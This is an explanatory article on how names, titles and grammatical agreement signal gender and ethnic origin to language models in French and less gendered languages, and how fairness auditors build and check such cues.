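# How language models read gender and origin from names, titles and grammar in French and less gendered languages

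## How languages mark gender and how fairness audits work

Languages differ in how much a sentence reveals about a person's gender. The English sentence "The new employee arrived on Monday" doesn't indicate the employee's gender. The French "La nouvelle employée est arrivée lundi" has a feminine article, adjective, noun and participle, and all four change if the employee is a man ("Le nouvel employé est arrivé lundi"). The Finnish "Uusi työntekijä saapui maanantaina" doesn't indicate gender either. In the next sentence, English would use "she" or "he", while Finnish uses the same pronoun, "hän", for everybody.

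These differences matter when testing whether a language model, a program that reads and produces text, treats women and men alike. The usual test is a fairness audit, in which the auditor gives the model texts that differ in a cue to a person's gender or ethnic origin and compares the results. A cue is any part of a text from which a reader or a model can infer either one. English has few cues to gender and French has many, so the same audit tests slightly different things in the two languages.

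### Three types of language

Grammatical gender sorts a language's nouns into classes, such as masculine and feminine, with which other words must agree. The class names are misleading. French puts tables in the feminine class and necklaces in the masculine, and Curzan (2003), in *Gender Shifts in the History of English*, notes that no feature of the objects explains this. To identify grammatical gender, linguists look for agreement, in which an article, adjective, participle or pronoun changes form to match the noun's gender. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns and Their Co-Occurring Adjectives and Verbs* (2020) describes a continuum in the number of classes, from Turkish, which has none, to languages such as Swahili, which have tens of gender-like classes.

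For an audit, a coarser division into three types is enough. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, have neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns, though they still have words like "woman" and "mother". Notional gender languages, such as English, mark a person's gender mainly in pronouns and a few nouns, such as "waitress". In grammatical gender languages, such as French, Italian and German, every noun belongs to a gender class, even if it names an object.

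Referential gender is the gender of the person a word refers to. It matches grammatical gender for most nouns that name people, which is why "la nouvelle employée" is a woman. But "recrue" (recruit) is a feminine noun whoever the recruit is, so "La nouvelle recrue est arrivée lundi" does not indicate the person's gender, even though it has as many feminine forms as the sentence about the employee.

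When a noun's grammatical gender differs from the gender of the person it refers to, some words agree with the noun and others with the person. Curzan describes a pattern that the linguist Greville Corbett found across languages, in which articles and adjectives next to the noun are the most likely to agree with the noun, and personal pronouns are the most likely to agree with the person. The German "Mädchen" (girl) is neuter and takes neuter articles and adjectives, but a later pronoun may be either neuter "es" or feminine "sie". Similarly, in French, an "il" (he) two sentences after "la recrue" (the recruit) is better evidence of the recruit's gender than the article "la" is.

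### Why the languages differ

Whether a language has grammatical gender depends partly on its ancestry. Turkic languages such as Turkish and Uralic languages such as Finnish generally don't have it, while most Indo-European languages do. French and English both descend from languages with three genders. French has lost one of the three, and English nouns no longer have gender.

Latin had a neuter as well as a masculine and a feminine. Neuter endings differed from masculine ones in only two grammatical cases, so the two classes could merge easily. But the neuter plural ended in -a, like the feminine singular, and speakers came to treat some of these plurals as feminine nouns. French "joie" (joy), for example, is feminine although its Latin source, "gaudium", was neuter. In *Lost in Translation?*, Chatterjee, Schöffel and colleagues (2026) counted 3,055 shifts from neuter to masculine and 1,448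 from neuter to feminine in medieval Occitan, a close relative of French from the south of the country. The older account, in which the neuter disappeared from the spoken Latin of the late Empire, is probably too simple. The linguist Michele Loporcaro rejects it in a book on gender in the Romance languages, and the bookseller Lavoisier's description of the book adds that several Romance varieties still have more than two genders.

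French has two grammatical genders and no neutral one for a person of unknown gender. The Académie française, the body that watches over the language, argued in 1984 that one of the two therefore had to serve for both sexes, and that French had inherited the masculine for this role from Latin. The use of a masculine form for a mixed group or a person of unknown gender is called the generic masculine. Whether readers take it as neutral is a separate, empirical question.

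Old English had a gender system much like modern German's. Its word for "woman", "wif", was neuter. According to *Loss of Gender in English*, the system began to break down in the north of England in the tenth century, and the loss spread south until it was complete by the middle of the fourteenth. Nouns, articles and adjectives lost most of their endings, and only the pronouns still distinguished gender. Curzan explains that speakers then increasingly chose the pronoun by the person, because nothing else in the sentence agreed with the noun and nouns of different genders were available for the same person. That is why "she" in an English text is a fairly direct cue to referential gender, with exceptions such as ships.

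### What French marks and what it leaves open

French agreement works the same way for people and things. In Curzan's example, "Une petite boîte est arrivée de Paris" (a small box has come from Paris), the article, adjective and participle are all feminine because "boîte" is. When the subject is a person, the same endings usually show that person's gender, though articles, adjectives and participles all have some forms that don't show gender.

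| Part of the sentence | Differs for a woman and a man | Same for both |
|---|---|---|
| Article | le / la, un / une | l' before a vowel; plural les, des |
| Adjective | compétent / compétente | efficace, dynamique |
| Past participle | with "être": il est arrivé / elle est arrivée | with "avoir": il a travaillé / elle a travaillé |
| Pronoun | il / elle; direct object le / la | je, tu, vous; indirect object lui |
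| Job title | directeur / directrice | architecte, comptable, artiste |
| Possessive | none | son, sa, ses |

The French past participle agrees with the subject when the auxiliary is "être" (to be), so "elle est arrivée" (she arrived) has a feminine -e as well as a feminine pronoun. With "avoir" (to have) it does not agree with the subject, so in "elle a travaillé" (she worked) only the pronoun marks gender. It agrees instead with a direct object that comes before it. In "je l'ai recrutée" (I hired her), the final -e is the only sign that the person hired was a woman. The difference is often inaudible, as with "recruté" and "recrutée", so a model that reads text gets a cue that a listener would miss.

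"Je" has one form for everyone, but words that agree with it can reveal the writer's gender in a first-person cover letter. "Je suis motivée" shows that the writer is a woman, whereas "j'ai dirigé une équipe" (I led a team) doesn't indicate gender. "Lui" is neutral only as an indirect object, as in "je lui ai écrit" (I wrote to him or her). After a preposition it is masculine, as in "avec lui" (with him), and the feminine is "elle". Nouns such as "architecte" are epicene, meaning that they have one form for women and men, but an article before them often shows the gender, as in "une architecte" for a woman.

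Possessives are one place where English reveals more about a person's gender than French does. English possessives agree with the owner, while French ones agree with the thing owned, so "his office" and "her office" are both "son bureau", and "his car" and "her car" are both "sa voiture". Translating an English reference letter into French therefore removes the cue in every "his" or "her" and adds new ones in the adjectives and participles.

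### Feminine job titles

Job titles are the least settled part of the French system because usage has changed quickly, and at different speeds in different countries. Québec led the change from the late 1970s (Durand, 2019, *Grand chambardement à l'Académie française*). France set up a terminology commission in 1984, but the Académie française resisted feminine titles for decades. In Belgium, the French Community's council adopted a decree on feminine titles on 9 June 1993 without consulting the country's own language academy (Goosse and Wilmet, 1993, *À propos de la féminisation*).

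The Académie française opposed only some feminine job titles. In *La féminisation des noms de métiers, fonctions, grades ou titres* (2014), it points out that its dictionary had accepted "avocate" (lawyer), "postière" (postal worker) and "aviatrice" in 1935. It rejected forms such as "professeure", "ingénieure" and "auteure", which it called barbarisms. It also rejected feminine names for official functions, arguing that an office is distinct from whoever holds it.

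On 28 February 2019 the Académie adopted a new report by a large majority. It then had 36 members, five of them women, according to the World Economic Forum's *France says 'oui' to feminine job titles* (2019). The report, *La féminisation des noms de métiers et de fonctions*, finds "aucun obstacle de principe" (no obstacle in principle) to feminine names for jobs and professions. It says the forms in -eure, which the Académie had called barbarisms five years earlier, do not threaten the structure of the language. It also accepts most feminine names for public functions and says "présidente" should raise no difficulty for a woman head of state. A critic in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Féminisation des noms de métiers* thought the Académie had done the least it could get away with. The criticism has some force for official functions, where the report keeps many of the old reservations, but the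 Académie clearly reversed its position on the -eure forms.

According to the report, a noun ending in -eur usually takes -euse if it has a corresponding verb ("contrôler", "contrôleuse"). Many nouns in -teur take -trice ("rédactrice"), and others increasingly take -eure. Some titles still have competing feminine forms, such as "autrice" and "auteure" for a woman author. The Académie also observes that resistance to feminine forms increases with professional rank, and that many women lawyers dislike being called "avocate". It would let women keep the masculine title if they prefer it.

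"Directrice" is strong evidence that a person is a woman, but "directeur" is weaker evidence of a man because it may refer to a woman who prefers that title or appear in a generic job description. How much weaker depends on the date, the country and the seniority of the post.

### How a model turns text into a result

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for tokens with similar meanings. It then recalculates these numbers several times based on the surrounding tokens, so the same word "comptable" (accountant) ends up with different numbers in "la comptable" and "le comptable". The model has no separate field for gender that an auditor could inspect.

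Chatterjee and colleagues used this property to predict the grammatical gender of Occitan nouns. Their program turns a sentence into lists of numbers, and a small network turns the list for one noun into two raw scores, one for masculine and one for feminine. In one version they hide the noun, so that the program has to work mainly from the articles and adjectives around it, together with the noun's Latin origin. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities. The same function works for a model choosing between "yes" and "no" as its next word:

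P(yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the raw scores for "yes" and "no" and e is about 2.718. Suppose that a model asked whether to interview a candidate has a = 2 and b = 1. The probability of "yes" is then about 73 percent. If changing "il" to "elle" lowers a to 1.8, the probability falls to about 69 percent. A program that always takes the likelier word answers "yes" both times, and an auditor who sees only the answers will miss the change.

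A model writes a longer answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before calculating the next. It can produce a score the same way, as when someone asks for a mark out of ten and it writes "7", or the score can come directly from a small network like the one in the Occitan study. To rank candidates, a search system commonly calculates one embedding for the job advertisement and one for each CV, then sorts the CVs by how close their embeddings are to the advertisement's. A cue can shift the numbers in any of these methods, and nobody can tell by how much from reading the CV.

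### From the correspondence study to the matched pair

Economists could not inspect employers' reasoning either, so they used correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers equivalent applications that differ in a demographic cue and compare the responses. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service.

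The researchers used applicants' names to signal race. From Massachusetts birth certificates of 1974 to 1979, they picked first names far more frequent among White or among African-American babies, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped names that people did not reliably associate with the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but not to many respondents. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each kind to have an African-American name. Because they assigned the names at random, any systematic gap in responses had to come from the names.

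Résumés with White names led to a callback, a phone call or e-mail inviting the applicant to interview, 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for résumés with African-American names. Eight more years of experience would have raised the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.3 points for White names but by only half a point for African-American names, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study provides much less evidence about gender, because the researchers used almost only female names for administrative and clerical jobs. In sales, where they used both male and female names, women received slightly more callbacks than men, but the difference was well within chance.

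Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge several limits to their experiment. It measured callbacks rather than jobs or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the name or recognised what it was meant to convey, and people with racially distinctive names may not be typical of their group. Newspaper advertisements are also only one route to work. Audits of language models have similar limits, since a model's score is not a hiring decision and a test prompt is only one way of using a model. The uncertainties about names are the most serious limit when auditors test a model in a language they know less well. Researchers have since run similar experiments on French employers too.

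A model makes one thing easier. An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would become suspicious, which is one reason why Bertrand and Mullainathan had to vary their résumés and rely on chance to even out the differences. A model that handles each request separately has no memory of the first version when it reads the second. The auditor can therefore use a matched pair, two versions of a text that differ only in a demographic cue, and compare the outcomes directly. The disparity is the average difference over all the pairs:

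D = (1/n) × Σ (outcome for the woman's version − outcome for the man's version)

With scores out of ten, a disparity of −0.2 means the woman's version scored 0.2 points lower on average. With yes-or-no decisions, the auditor counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so the disparity is a difference in percentage points, like the 3.2 points in the American study.

An average can hide differences in treatment that cancel out. Bertrand and Mullainathan also looked at each advertisement separately. They found that 8.4 percent of employers favoured the White applicants, 3.5 percent favoured the African-American ones, and 88 percent treated them equally, mostly by calling nobody. If the first two groups had been the same size, the average gap would have been close to zero, even though about one employer in eight treated the applicants differently. A careful audit reports both the disparity and how often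 the two versions of a pair receive different outcomes.

Disparities are also hard to compare across languages. In a matched pair, the two versions of the French sentence about the employee differ in four words. The English sentence marks gender only if a pronoun, title or name is added, and the Finnish one needs a title, a name or an explicit word such as "woman". A larger disparity in French may mean that the model has a stronger preference in French, or only that the French sentence contains more gender cues.

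## Choosing names and titles, and checking how models read them

First names are a convenient cue for audits that cover several languages, because an auditor can put them into a text in almost any language, including genderless ones such as Finnish and Turkish. But a name only works as a cue if the model reads it as the auditor intended, and that can vary between models and between languages. The recognition rate is the share of cases in which a model reads a cue as intended. An auditor who finds no disparity but hasn't measured this rate can't tell whether the model treated women and men alike or failed to recognize their gender from the names.

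### How a model infers gender from a name

A text that mentions someone called Claire usually also contains "she" and "her" or, in French, feminine adjectives and participles. Models learn these associations from their training text, so names that are common there tend to be the safest cues. For this reason, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT as a hiring manager, used the 25 most popular male and female names from the US Census Bureau.

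A model can infer gender from spelling when it has rarely or never seen a name. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented names. ChatGPT and an open model called Vicuna were each given 16 sentence openings, such as "Although Pelcra was sick..." or "Although Pelcrad was sick...", a thousand times each, and the researchers recorded the pronoun that followed. ChatGPT used a feminine pronoun for 71 percent of the names ending in a vowel and 25 percent of those ending in a consonant. Vicuna did so for 40 and 2 percent. The ChatGPT version dates from February 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern matches English naming, in which women's names end in a vowel more often than men's.

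That rule would work less well in French. The women's names Claire and Laurence end in a written vowel but a spoken consonant, and so do the men's names Philippe and Alexandre. In a few countries, such as Russia, the surname shows gender too.

Some names are common for both women and men, and older models handled these badly. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could label first names as male, female or neutral, using birth records from the United States, France and the Canadian province of Alberta. A name could count as neutral if girls and boys each made up at least 10 percent of the babies who received it in a given year. The table shows the percentage of French names that each model labelled correctly from the name alone.

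| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 96 | 9 |
| Llama 3 | 92 | 95 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89 | 94 | 14 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72 | 89 | 38 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 15 | 92 |

Llama 2 called almost every name neutral, so its 92 percent score doesn't show skill. The other models usually chose male or female. The low threshold for neutrality makes them look somewhat worse than they were. A name could count as neutral even if 88 percent of the people who have it are female, so "female" would usually be the right guess. Names also change gender over the decades, but telling the models the person's birth year mostly didn't help. Claude 3 Haiku's score on neutral French names fell from 14 to 5 percent when it had the year.

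Newer models more often decline to answer. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model run on their own hardware. One sample was 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose gender a research assistant had coded from public profiles. The models could answer "Unknown", and each was correct for 97 or 98 percent of the authors it did label. Gender recognition is close to solved for common Western names, but remains difficult for names shared between countries and names from other parts of the world.

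### The same name in different countries

Many names have a different usual gender in different countries.

| Name | In one country | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea | man in Italy | woman in Germany |
| Nicola | man in Italy | woman in Germany |
| Jean | man in France | woman in English-speaking countries |
| Laurence | woman in France | man in English-speaking countries |
| Camille | woman or man in France | usually a woman in the United States |

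*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives the first two examples and adds that Germany accepted the Italian usage only after a court judgment. If an auditor translates Jean Martin's CV from French into English and keeps the name, a model may read the man as a woman. The surname, address and language of the CV all help a model infer the country, but nobody knows in advance how much weight it will give them.

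Researchers who infer gender for large numbers of people usually supply the country along with the name. Boekhout, van der Weijden and Waltman (2021), in *Gender differences in scientific careers*, did this for almost seven million authors of scientific publications. They took the country from the authors' affiliations, so an Italian man called Andrea who had always worked in Germany would count as German, and probably as a woman. They accepted most gender estimates only if the probability was at least 90 percent. Under these rules, the gender of just under a third of authors in France remained unknown, about the same share as in South Korea. Epicene names and missing first names in the publication records may each explain part of that.

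Names like Camille are poor gender cues but useful for testing other cues. In a second experiment, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* took 25 gender-neutral names and added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each one. In French, agreement can also signal gender, as in "Camille est arrivée" and "Camille est arrivé". Since the name is the same in every version, a difference in outcome can't come from the age or class it suggests, or from its popularity.

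### Where name-to-gender tools fail

Auditors often check their lists of names with a name-to-gender tool, which looks up a first name and returns the more likely gender. The best known is Genderize.io. These tools work well for English names but less well for many others.

Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models to suggest names for people with various professions, academic subjects and hobbies, in Persian and in English. They then checked the names with Genderize.io and a competitor, Namsor. The tools disagreed on 13.16 percent of the Persian names, mostly rare, archaic or newly coined ones, and on 3.48 percent of the English names. In a manual check of 200 Persian names, Genderize.io was right 95 percent of the time and Namsor 86 percent. For English names, both were right about 98 percent of the time. Comparing two tools is an easy way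 to spot doubtful names, and an auditor with plenty of names to choose from can drop any on which the tools disagree.

Gender is much harder to infer from East Asian names in Latin letters. In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) ran the names of 4.5 million scientists through the tool gender-guesser, which returned a gender for around 90 percent of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but only about 10 percent of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones. The cue is often in the written character or the pronunciation, and spelling the name in Latin letters removes it.

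People who know these languages have the same problem. In one of the study's experiments, participants in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany chose scholars to feature in an advertisement. Telling them what share of their first choices were women raised the proportion who then picked a Western woman from 7.8 to 21.4 percent. It had no significant effect on the choice of East Asian women, even among Chinese and Korean participants. So the main problem seems to be missing information rather than readers' unfamiliarity with the names.

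Language models don't recover the gender information lost when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Pipal and colleagues tested this with 10,000 romanized given names from a shareholder database that records gender. To make the test hard, they chose half of the names from those that women and men share fairly evenly (20 to 80 percent female).

| Tool or model | Names labelled (%) | Agreement with the majority gender, among labelled names (%) |
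|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 87.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2 | 85.1 |

The models look more accurate partly because they mostly answered when the name was easy. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4 percent of the time. Gemini was still about seven points more accurate than Genderize.io on the names they both labelled. Giving Genderize.io the country raised its accuracy on labelled names by 3.3 points, but it then labelled only half of the names. An auditor who wants to include East Asian women and men in a French or English audit needs a second gender cue, such as a title or a pronoun.

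### Names as a cue to ethnic origin

Gender and origin need separate checks because a name can indicate one clearly but not the other. Most readers will recognise Wei Zhang as a Chinese name without knowing whether the person is a woman or a man. In France, Camille Martin could be a woman or a man, and the name suggests a French family without ruling out other origins.

Names matter especially in France because the country collects hardly any data on ethnicity. Its 1978 data protection law prohibits, with some exceptions, processing data that reveal a person's supposed racial or ethnic origin. On 15 November 2007 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. The court's commentary lists names, geographic origin and former nationality as examples of such data.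 The census asks about birthplace and nationality but not ethnicity, so researchers studying discrimination by origin usually use names.

These rules don't prevent an auditor from inventing a candidate called Karim Benali, since an invented person has no personal data to protect. But they leave the auditor with no French file of self-reported origins to check tools and models against. North Carolina's voter file records voters' self-reported race, and Pipal and colleagues used it for such a check on 19,998 voters.

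In France, names such as Karim, Fatima and Benali suggest a family from North Africa or, more loosely, from the Arab or Muslim world. They don't indicate the person's birthplace, nationality or religious practice. Haddad, for example, is a surname found among Lebanese Christians as well as in North Africa. Mamadou Diallo suggests West Africa, and Da Silva suggests Portugal or Brazil. Some first names, such as Sarah and Adam, are popular with Muslim, Jewish and Christian families, so the surname is needed to suggest the family's origin.

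A name like Pierre Martin suggests a family with a long history in France, but it is weak evidence about skin colour. Many people from Guadeloupe and Martinique, where most of the population is Black, have names like this. An audit based on names can therefore test how a model treats people with North African names, but it is of little use for testing how it treats Black French people from the Caribbean.

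According to Insee (2026), the French statistics office, 77.9 percent of children born in France in 2025 have only their father's surname, so a child with an Algerian mother and a father called Martin will usually be called Martin. Immigrant families also differ in how far they choose first names typical of the new country, and Gautam and colleagues cite sociologists who study these choices as a sign of attitudes to assimilation. People whose names are most recognisable as belonging to a group are therefore only part of that group, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged about their own study.

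American results show that a first name can be a weak cue to origin. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) took the 50 first names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from each of three published lists. It gave models one of these names as the user's first name and asked whether the user was Black, White or "Unknown". GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black in 8.6 to 35.6 percent of cases, depending on the list, and Llama 3.1 did so in 4.7 to 11.2 percent. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, both models answered correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

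Full names work better than first names or surnames alone. When Pipal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the full names of North Carolina voters, it labelled 54 percent of them, compared with 29 percent from the surname alone and 10 percent from the first name alone. About 90 percent of its labels were correct in each case. It left about 70 percent of Black and White voters without a label, compared with 18 percent of Hispanic voters. One likely reason is that Black and White Americans share many surnames. North African names in France are probably closer to Hispanic names in the United States in this respect, so models may well recognise them more often, but only a test in French can confirm this.

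### What else a name conveys

A name that signals origin usually signals other things too, and a model may respond to any of them.

First names also suggest age, which is the easiest signal to overlook. Coulmont (2026), a report on French first names, finds that Marie and Jean were the most common names for babies from 1900 until the mid-1950s. Rayan, an Arabic name, became popular in France much later, so an auditor who compares it with Jean changes the man's apparent age as well as his apparent origin.

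Names are associated with social class within the majority population. Gautam and colleagues give the example of Kevin, which Germans associate with lower social status. The name has a similar reputation in France, so a CV from Kévin might receive a lower score than one from Augustin for reasons unrelated to origin.

Religion and origin often go together, and models can infer religion from names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that models inferred the religious sect of Lebanese voters with 64.3 percent accuracy, and caste in Indian land records with 74.0 percent. If a model treats Mohamed worse than Pierre, the auditor can't tell from that pair whether the model reacted to North African origin or to Islam. Adding names of North African Jews or Lebanese Christians would help separate the two, provided the model recognises them.

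A small group's names are almost by definition rare in the whole population, so rarity differs between groups. Rarity also depends on age. Coulmont reports that the 50 most popular names covered only 28.8 percent of girls and 32.2 percent of boys born in 2025, and that the top name now accounts for no more than 1 or 2 percent of births. An unusual name is therefore normal for a young French person and would be more noticeable on an older one.

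*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) compared several of these attributes. Small models were given short sentences with a blank, such as one about a 20-year high school reunion, and two first names to choose from. Across 300,000 answers, gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by age, popularity and race. The models generally preferred names that were female, older, more popular and more typical of White Americans. However, a forced choice between two names is very different from a hiring decision, and the order of the names affected the choice more than any of the four attributes. Still, if age and popularity can affect the choice more than race does, an auditor who studies race or origin has to control for them.

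Rare names also tend to break into more tokens. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) used 60 American names, and the tokenizer split 36 of the 42 Asian, Black and Hispanic names into several tokens, but 8 of the 18 White names. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens made little difference to their models' choices, but that may not hold for search systems that compare texts token by token.

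Choosing the most distinctive names can add a confound. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a hiring audit, reused a list from an earlier correspondence study that combines first names and surnames into about 500 names per group. The list's surnames for White applicants include Stoltzfus, Yoder and Byler. These are very distinctively White, but they are also typical of Amish and Mennonite families, so a model may associate them with farming or religion.

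### Is it legitimate to infer identity from a name?

Gautam and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using names as a proxy for people's gender or ethnicity, partly because of doubts about validity. Researchers can't know how often such inferences are wrong without asking the people concerned, and an error rate from one population doesn't carry over to another. Names that fit no single category also cause problems. If 60 percent of people with a name are women, counting all of them as women creates a systematic error, while leaving them out changes who is in the sample.

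Error rates also differ between groups. In a survey the paper cites, tools mislabelled the ethnicity of Filipino, Black, Middle Eastern and North African scholars 55 to 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for White, Chinese and Korean scholars. Tools with only two gender categories misclassify almost every non-binary person. Such errors can be an indignity. Correct inferences can also be dangerous when a government is looking for members of a persecuted group.

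Auditors can reply that they invent a person and change what the reader perceives, rather than inferring who a real person is. If a model reads Karim Benali as a man of North African origin, the cue has worked, whatever share of real Karims would describe themselves that way. Gautam and colleagues also distinguish identity from perception, and accept that some names may be a more valid measure of perception.

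I find no gap in this reply for invented CVs, but it doesn't cover everything auditors do.

An auditor who collects real CVs and sorts them by name is again inferring identity, so the problems above apply. A disparity found among people with recognisable names may not apply to the rest of their group. Sorting by name also leaves out non-binary people altogether, because hardly any name signals that someone is non-binary.

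The reply also depends on checking how people perceive the names, a step auditors often skip. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) took their White and Black names from the tradition of Bertrand and Mullainathan. They chose the Hispanic and Asian names themselves, and acknowledge that nobody outside the project had checked how people perceive those names.

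### Titles

A title can show gender when the name doesn't, and it lets an auditor vary gender and origin separately. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of how models imitate people from different groups, uses combinations such as "Ms. Hernandez", in which the title shows the gender and the surname suggests the origin. The French equivalents would be "Madame Benali" and "Monsieur Benali". Leaving out the first name also removes some information about age and class.

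"Madame" and "Monsieur" are among the clearest gender cues in French. Writing them in full is safer, because "M.", the abbreviation for "Monsieur", looks like a first initial. "Mademoiselle" is a bad choice for a matched pair because it suggests that a woman is young or unmarried, and no male title in current use does the same. It is also out of date in official French, since the prime minister told government departments in a circular of 21 February 2012 to remove it from their forms and use "Madame" for all women.

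Professional titles are less reliable cues to gender. "Docteure" clearly indicates a woman, but "docteur", like "directeur", may also refer to one. The abbreviation "Dr" usually doesn't indicate gender, although "Dre" for a woman is common in Québec. The English "Dr" is neutral, so an auditor who translates "la docteure Martin" as "Dr Martin" removes the cue.

Titles can also indicate gender in genderless languages. Finnish has "rouva" and "herra", and Turkish puts "Hanım" or "Bey" after a first name. The Finnish titles are rare in everyday use and might look odd on a CV.

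French forms may ask for titles less often in future. Mousse, an LGBT rights association, complained that the rail company SNCF Connect made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when buying tickets online. The French data protection authority rejected the complaint, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 9 January 2025 the court ruled that a rail company doesn't need a customer's title to carry out the contract, since it can address customers neutrally. A company could still rely on a legitimate interest to justify collecting titles, but only if they are strictly necessary for that interest, and the court pointed to the risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

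The judgment limits what companies may collect from customers. It doesn't stop anyone from writing "Madame" in a letter, or an auditor from using titles for invented people. But if fewer companies ask for a title, fewer of the records that models process will contain one, and tests that include a title in every text will become less realistic.

### Selecting the names

Insee's first-name file is the natural starting point for choosing French names. An older edition, *Fichier prénoms donnés par départements français entre 1900 et 2017*, gives the number of babies registered under each name by sex, year of birth and department. It covers only births in France, may be incomplete before 1946, and has no information on origin. A workable procedure has five steps.

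1. Fix the age of the invented person and use the matching birth years. For a candidate aged 35 in 2026, that means births around 1991.
2. For a gender cue, keep names that went to one sex at least 95 percent of the time in those years. This is stricter than the 85 percent that You and colleagues used, but there are enough names to afford it. Then remove names such as Jean and Laurence that change gender in another language of the audit.
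3. For an origin cue, draw up candidate first names and surnames and ask people in France what origin, age, social class and religion each full name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan did a simpler version of this in Chicago. The Insee file can't replace it, and it will also miss names that are common among immigrants but rare among people born in France.
4. Match the groups on birth years and frequency. North African names will often be rarer than the most popular French ones, so it helps to include a set of equally rare French names. If the model treats these like popular French names, rarity is unlikely to explain a disparity.
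5. Use several names per group, ideally 20 or more, and combine first names and surnames in different ways. With one name per group, as Young and Matthews point out, nobody can distinguish the effect of the group from a peculiarity of the name.

A gender audit in several languages can use the same names throughout if each name has the same gender in every language. An origin audit can't, because Claire Martin is a majority name in a French text but looks foreign in a Finnish one. The Finnish version needs Finnish names for its majority group.

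### Measuring the recognition rate

The auditor now asks each model, in each language, what gender or origin it infers from each name, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. The recognition rate is the product of two shares that Pipal and colleagues report separately:

recognition rate = share of names the model labels × share of those labels that are as intended

For Gemini and the Chinese names, this is 28.4 percent × 87.7 percent, or about 25 percent. Reporting only the 87.7 percent would make a cue that mostly fails look like a good one.

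The auditor should ask the question in a separate request, so that it can't influence the audit's scores or decisions. The request should use the same text as the audit, because a CV includes an address, a school and a language that a bare name lacks. To test the name alone in French, the auditor has to keep the text free of grammatical agreement that reveals gender.

Some models have a default answer. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2, another open model, inferred that nearly every user was White when the prompt contained no cue. Such a model would label almost every White name correctly even if the name had no effect on its answer. The auditor should therefore ask the same question about a text with no name and compare the two results.

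The wording of the question also affects whether a model answers. In tests by Pipal and colleagues, one version led Claude Haiku 4.5 to refuse for 99 percent of names. Adding the voter's county, which should have made the question easier, lowered the share of voters it labelled from 54 to 31 percent, possibly because the request looked more like a query about a real person. An indirect test can avoid such refusals. Instead of asking for a gender, Cai and colleagues had a model finish a sentence and checked which pronoun it used. In French, an auditor can also check participles and adjectives, though a masculine form may be only a default.

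A refusal or an "Unknown" doesn't prove that the name has no effect. OLMo-2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with that dialect than those of the other two models. But Tonneau and colleagues also found that where a model's own inference about race significantly predicted its advice, that inference had a larger effect than the race the researchers meant to signal. The recognition rate is therefore informative but incomplete, and a second type of cue is a useful check. In the same study, a single cue pointed to a disparity in a different direction from the majority of cues in 22.6 percent of comparisons for gender and 32.4 percent for race, though that cue was rarely the name. In a French audit, the second cue could be a title or grammatical agreement.

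Small lists give imprecise rates. If a model recognises 18 of 20 names, its rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. Asking about the same 20 names a hundred times doesn't narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of names. The rate also depends on whether it is averaged over names or people. In Israeli records that Gautam and colleagues cite, fewer than 3 percent of first names covered 91 percent of the population, so a model could fail on most names and still be right about most people.

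The auditor should replace poorly recognised names before looking at any outcomes, since dropping them afterwards would let the auditor choose the result. If the model recognises a name in French but not in English, the auditor should remove it from both lists so that the tests in the two languages use the same names.

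## Deciding whether masculine wording is neutral

Some parts of an audit should contain no gender cue. The woman's and the man's versions of the CV share a job advertisement and an instruction to the model, so a masculine noun in the advertisement or the instruction could affect both results. When an auditor tests names alone, the rest of the CV must not reveal the person's gender. A neutral version also helps interpret a disparity. If the woman's version scores 6.8 and the man's 7.0, a neutral score of 7.0 suggests that the model marks women down, while 6.8 suggests that it marks men up.

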